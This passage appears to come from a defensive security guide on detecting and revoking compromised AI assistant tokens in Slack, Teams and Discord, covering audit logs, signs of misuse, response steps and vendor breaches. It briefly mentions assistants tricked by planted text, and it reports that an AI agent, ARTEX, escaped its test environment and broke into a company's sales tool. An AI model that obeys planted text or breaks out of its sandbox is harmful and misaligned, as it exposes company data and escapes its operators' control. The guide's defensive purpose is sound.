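- The assistant responds only to the on-call engineers' user IDs.
- Feeds that include customers' text post in a separate channel that the assistant hasn't joined.
- The assistant can't exchange messages with any assistant that reads private channels.

An assistant connected to databases or code needs more safeguards, starting with read-only access and an approval step before it deletes or publishes anything. The remaining risk for the incident assistant is that planted text could make a summary wrong. An engineer should read the thread before restarting a system because of a summary.

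## Detecting a compromise and cutting off access

Even with these controls, someone may steal the assistant's token or trick the assistant, and the company then has to notice and cut off access. How much the company can find out depends on the platform, the plan it pays for and the logs it turned on beforehand.

### What each platform records

| Log | What a company needs to get it | What it shows about an app | App reading messages |
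|---|---|---|---|
| Slack audit logs | Enterprise plan | Installations, new scopes, channel joins, file downloads | Only through Slack's MCP server |
| Slack integration logs | An administrator's user token | Apps added, removed, disabled or given more scopes, and who did it | No |
| Slack access logs | Paid plan | The network addresses and client programs each user connects from | No |
| Microsoft 365 audit log | On by default, with some details only on a premium licence | Apps added, messages fetched through Microsoft Graph | Yes |
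| Microsoft Graph activity logs | Entra ID P1 or P2 licence, Azure subscription, setup in advance | Every request to Graph | Yes |
| Discord audit log | View Audit Log permission | Administrative actions in the past 45 days | No |

The last column shows the biggest gap for Slack customers: Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists no event for an app fetching a channel's messages with an ordinary history request. Someone could copy 900 public channels with a stolen user token and leave little or nothing in the audit log. Slack says the list is incomplete, so a company can check whether its log records these requests by reading a test channel with a test token and then searching the log.

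Slack logs an event when an AI app reads a channel or thread, or runs a search, through its MCP server. A company that connects its assistants this way gets a much better record of their normal work. But a thief with the same token could presumably avoid these logs by sending ordinary requests that bypass the MCP server.

Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* shows that when an app causes an event that Slack logs, the entry includes the app's name, its scopes and the network address it used.

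Companies without an Enterprise plan have fewer logs to check. The documentation for Slack's *team.integrationLogs method* mentions no paid plan, but the log covers only changes to apps. Slack's *team.accessLogs method* returns the first and last time each user connected from a given IP address with a given program. This might show that a manager's account had begun connecting from another country. It is unclear whether a thief's requests for message history would appear, because Slack says only that the log covers logins and requests "typically made when accessing Slack".

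A credential proxy's record doesn't fill this gap, because it misses requests that a thief sends straight to Slack from another computer.

Microsoft records more. It says its audit log has one event for fetching a single Teams message (`MessageRead`) and another for fetching several (`MessagesListed`). It logs these only for requests through Graph, so employees' ordinary reading in Teams doesn't make app activity hard to find. Both events once required a premium licence. arishojaswi (2024) announced in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* that customers with standard licences would get them too, although a field about the app's access remained premium.

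An app can also subscribe to a Teams channel and receive each new message without requesting it. The log records this as `SubscribedToMessages`, so an investigator who searches only for reads will miss it.

Graph activity logs also record the app, the network address, the item requested and the size of the reply. Microsoft estimates about 15 gigabytes of these logs a month for 1,000 users, so the example company of 400 people would produce about 6. At that volume, cost is a weak reason to leave them off.

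Microsoft's Teams log can also attribute a membership change to the wrong person. Microsoft warns that if someone makes the change through certain other tools, including the Graph interface for Microsoft 365 groups, the log names one of the team's existing owners instead. An investigator should check the Entra ID or group logs before blaming that owner, and should do so soon, because Microsoft keeps Entra ID's activity logs for only 7 to 30 days, depending on the licence.

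Discord's *Audit Logs Resource* covers administrative actions, which would include a bot changing a role or deleting a channel. Reading messages isn't an administrative action, so someone with a stolen token could copy a server's history without adding a log entry.

### Signs of misuse

| Sign | Why an assistant's normal work can hide it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from a new network address | A vendor's assistant may change address whenever the vendor adds servers | Slack audit logs, Graph activity logs |
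| Bulk history requests | The assistant reads long discussions to summarise them | Graph activity logs; on Slack, unexplained rate-limit errors |
| Joins to many channels | Colleagues keep adding the assistant to new channels | `user_channel_join` in Slack's audit log, which also names anyone who sent an invitation |
| File downloads | The assistant opens attachments to answer questions | `file_downloaded` in Slack's audit log |
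| Posts at odd times, in unusual places or with unfamiliar links | The assistant writes something different every time | Colleagues' reports, and the assistant's own record of what it posted |

Data theft through an assistant's token is much easier to detect when the assistant has a narrow job and normally makes few requests. Suppose the invented company's incident assistant fetches ten threads a day, with one request for each. Copying the 20,000 messages in its 12 channels would take about 100 requests at Slack's recommended batch size, ten times its normal daily total. If a general assistant instead answers five questions a day from each of the 400 employees and makes three requests per answer, it makes 6,000 requests a day, and another 100 would raise that total by less than 2%.

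On Slack nobody can directly count the history requests a thief makes with a stolen token, but those requests may cause rate-limit errors for the assistant. Slack sets its ordinary rate limits per app, so the thief's requests probably use up the same allowance. If the assistant starts getting these errors when it isn't busy, someone should check whether another program is using its token.

On Enterprise plans, Slack also looks for unusual behaviour and adds "anomaly" events to the audit log, but these are less useful for apps than for users. Slack's *Anomalous events* lists unexpected request volume and scraping for users only. It lists unusual network addresses for both, but the description refers to user tokens, so a company shouldn't rely on that event to catch a stolen bot token.

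Slack can warn a company about activity from a cloud provider's IP addresses, which is unusual for an employee but normal for an assistant. The company can tell Slack to trust certain addresses and stop flagging them, but it should list only the assistant's own address, since someone who steals the token can rent a server from the same provider.

A single anomaly is rarely enough to declare an incident, so Slack's engineers recommend looking for several together. An unfamiliar client program and a burst of downloads suggest that someone is scraping data. If the network address is also unfamiliar, an outsider may have the employee's login. The engineers also suggest comparing alert counts with past ones. For example, if no user has ever set off more than three download alerts in a day, a fourth is worth investigating.

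These signs are weaker when someone has tricked the assistant with planted text, so the company also has to check what the assistant posted and where. Personal agents are also hard to spot. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an agent that signs in with an employee's saved password looks like the employee to the app.

### How fast attackers use a leaked secret

ARTEX is a program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in after a person sets the goal. Its developer released it on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), Microsoft has seen attackers use it since August to search GitHub for leaked secrets and use any that work on companies' Azure and Microsoft 365 accounts. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five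 minutes.

Google described another intrusion with such tools, in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a group it links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but confirmed activity inside only nine.

The five-minute theft is a single case, probably one of the fastest, and it involved Microsoft's cloud rather than a chat platform. But a stolen Slack token should be at least as quick to use, since the thief can test it with one request. Copying the incident assistant's channels would then take about two minutes.

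Microsoft usually delivers Graph activity logs within 30 minutes but occasionally takes two hours. In a five-minute theft, the data could be gone 25 minutes before the first log entry arrives. Microsoft and the security company GitGuardian therefore advise companies to revoke any secret that appears in a public repository without waiting for proof of abuse. Many companies don't do this, and GitGuardian found that about 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked four years later. It also counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025.

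An alert may also never come. A security researcher was testing an agent called ARTEX when it escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes software for developers. WorkOS's monitoring didn't flag the bulk download of customer data. The researcher came forward and deleted the data, which a criminal would not have done.

A decoy can help on Slack, where the logs don't show ordinary reads. A security team can post a fake database password in a channel that the assistant reads and set an alert for anyone who tries it. Microsoft says decoys reduced the ARTEX traffic that reached real systems. A thief who takes messages but never tries the password won't set off the alert.

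### The response in order

1. **Preserve the logs.** Export the platform's logs, copy the assistant's own logs and leave its server intact. Record the token's scopes and channels now, because the token can't return them after revocation. If this would take more than a few minutes, revoke first.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** Include refresh tokens, the app-level token and every employee's user token for the app, not just the bot token.
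3. **Uninstall the app, or replace its secrets.** Someone with the client secret may be able to get new tokens. Someone with the signing secret, which proves to the app that a message came from Slack, can send the assistant fake events.
4. **Remove anything it created.** Look for webhooks, workflows, new channels, public file links, scheduled messages and accounts it invited. Slack's audit log can list everything done by one account.
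5. **Work out what it could read.** Repeat the earlier count using the channels the app belonged to during the exposure, not just those it belongs to today. On Slack, assume that the thief read all of them. On Teams, the logs may justify a shorter list.
6. **Replace every secret in those channels.** Start with the ones that open the most important systems, and check those systems' logs for use by the thief.
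7. **Warn staff about the messages it posted.** Say when and where each one appeared and whose name was on it, and ask anyone who followed a link or approved an app to report it. Save copies before deleting the messages.
8. **Reinstall with fewer scopes.** Wait until the company knows how the token leaked, or the thief may simply take the new one.

A team of several people can do steps four to seven at the same time, and the warning should go out as soon as someone finds a false message.

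After step two, someone should test the old token from the assistant's own server. Slack returns the same error, `invalid_auth`, for an invalid token and for a request from an address that isn't on the app's list of allowed addresses. A test from a laptop could therefore fail even though the token still works from the server.

On Teams, administrators should remove the app's client secrets and certificates, including any the attacker added. The audit log records these additions as new credentials on a "service principal", Microsoft's term for an app's account. A Graph token that Microsoft has already issued may keep working until it expires, usually within about an hour.

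Searching for secrets takes the most judgement. Microsoft notes that people paste credentials into Teams messages, documents and screenshots, and that tools that look for fixed patterns miss credentials that are partly hidden or split across several messages. After searching for known credential prefixes, the team should ask each channel's regular members which passwords and keys they have shared there.

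### Why changing a password may not end an app's access

An app that connects through OAuth never receives the employee's password, so changing the password doesn't necessarily affect the app's token. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a security vendor's article about Google Workspace, states that stolen OAuth tokens survive password resets. An app with application permissions in Microsoft Graph doesn't use any employee's login.

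Signing the employee out is not enough either. On Enterprise plans, Slack can automatically end a user's sessions after certain anomalies, but Slack says this doesn't apply to apps. The user can also immediately sign back in.

Deactivating the employee's account stops a user token, according to Slack's list of errors, but the app's bot token keeps working, as the make.com experiment showed. Slack's audit log records an `app_token_preserved` event when Slack keeps an app's token after removing the app's owner or installer. An auditor should look for this event whenever an administrator leaves.

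### A morning at the invented company

In this example, the incident assistant has its three scopes and 12 channels, but the company hasn't restricted the token to its server's address or turned on token rotation.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | An engineer uploads a script containing the bot token to a public GitHub repository |
| 09:04 | An attacker's agent finds the token and confirms that it works |
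| 09:06 | The agent finishes copying 20,000 messages |
| 09:10 | The agent posts a false login link in two incident channels |
| 09:40 | A colleague asks why the assistant wants everyone to log in again |
| 09:45 | An administrator records the token's scopes and channels, starts the log export and revokes the token |
| 09:50 | The administrator tests the old token from the server and uninstalls the app |
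| 10:00 | The security team warns staff about the two posts, saves copies and deletes them |
| 10:15 | Two people start searching the 12 channels, while a third checks what the app created |
| 12:00 | They have found a database password and two API keys |
| 13:00 | The owners have replaced all three and are checking their systems' logs from 09:04 onwards |
| 10:00 the next day | The company reinstalls the app, with its token in a secret store and restricted to the server's address |

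The attacker could use the Slack token for 41 minutes, but had the database password for almost four hours. The team could have shortened the second period by asking the channels' members about passwords in its 10:00 warning.

Revoking the token would have protected the messages only if it had happened within four minutes of the upload. Restricting the addresses that could use the token would have stopped the agent from using it at 09:04. GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognises, might have stopped the leak at 09:00.

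### After a break-in at the vendor

When the token leaks from a vendor's servers, the company depends on the vendor for much of what it knows, and the vendor's first account may be too narrow. Hyperagent, an AI agent service, used Composio to connect to its customers' other accounts, so it was a customer of the breached company and a vendor itself. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) gives its response by date:

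- On 21 May Composio disclosed the break-in. Late that night it indicated that the attack had affected a small number of Hyperagent customers' GitHub tokens.
- On 22 May Hyperagent told those customers and explained how to check their GitHub accounts.
- On 23 May Hyperagent found more unusual activity in its Composio account, and Composio could no longer rule out the theft of other tokens. Hyperagent disabled every connection that went through Composio.
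- On 24 May it gave customers a page listing each connection and its status.

Connections to services other than GitHub therefore stayed active for about two days after the disclosure. Salesloft customers had a similar problem when Salesloft's first notice mentioned only Salesforce. On the first day, a company should revoke every token the vendor held, since reconnecting an assistant later does much less harm than missing a token.

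An organization should cut off a compromised assistant's access on the chat platform itself. Hyperagent warns that disconnecting an account on its page deletes Hyperagent's copy of the credential but doesn't revoke access at the other service. For Slack, an administrator has to remove the vendor's app from the workspace. Hyperagent also independently checked that the tokens Composio reported as revoked no longer worked.

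Neither Composio nor Hyperagent could cancel keys that customers had typed in by hand. The same may apply to the bot token of a Slack app that a company created itself, if the company pasted the token into a vendor's settings. The company has to revoke that token itself.

The people to tell include:

- the Slack or Microsoft 365 administrators, who can cut off access
- employees whose user tokens the vendor held
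- the owners of any passwords or keys in the exposed channels
- other companies that share those channels
- customers whose information appeared there
- the company's lawyers, on the first day.

The lawyers need to know early because notification deadlines can be short. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that controls personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A vendor that handles the data on the company's behalf must notify the company without undue delay. Other countries and contracts set different rules.

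The company should ask the vendor for:

- a list of its stolen or possibly stolen tokens, with their types and scopes
- the start and end of the exposure, with the time zone
- the attacker's network addresses and other identifying details
- whether refresh tokens, the client secret or the signing secret also leaked
- when the vendor revoked each token, and whether it did so at Slack or only deleted its own copy
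- the vendor's record of requests made with the company's token
- what the vendor has confirmed, and what it merely can't rule out.

Composio published the addresses associated with its attacker, and Hyperagent advised customers to check their own logs for them. On Slack, this works only for events that Slack logs, so finding no match doesn't mean that nobody read the messages. The vendor's records help if the attacker worked from inside the vendor's servers, but they won't include requests made elsewhere with a copied token.

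Teams customers may be able to find out more about a break-in than the app's vendor can. Microsoft's Graph activity logs don't show a vendor what its app did in a customer's tenant, so each customer has to collect its own logs. A customer that turned them on before the break-in can look up which messages the app requested and from what IP address.
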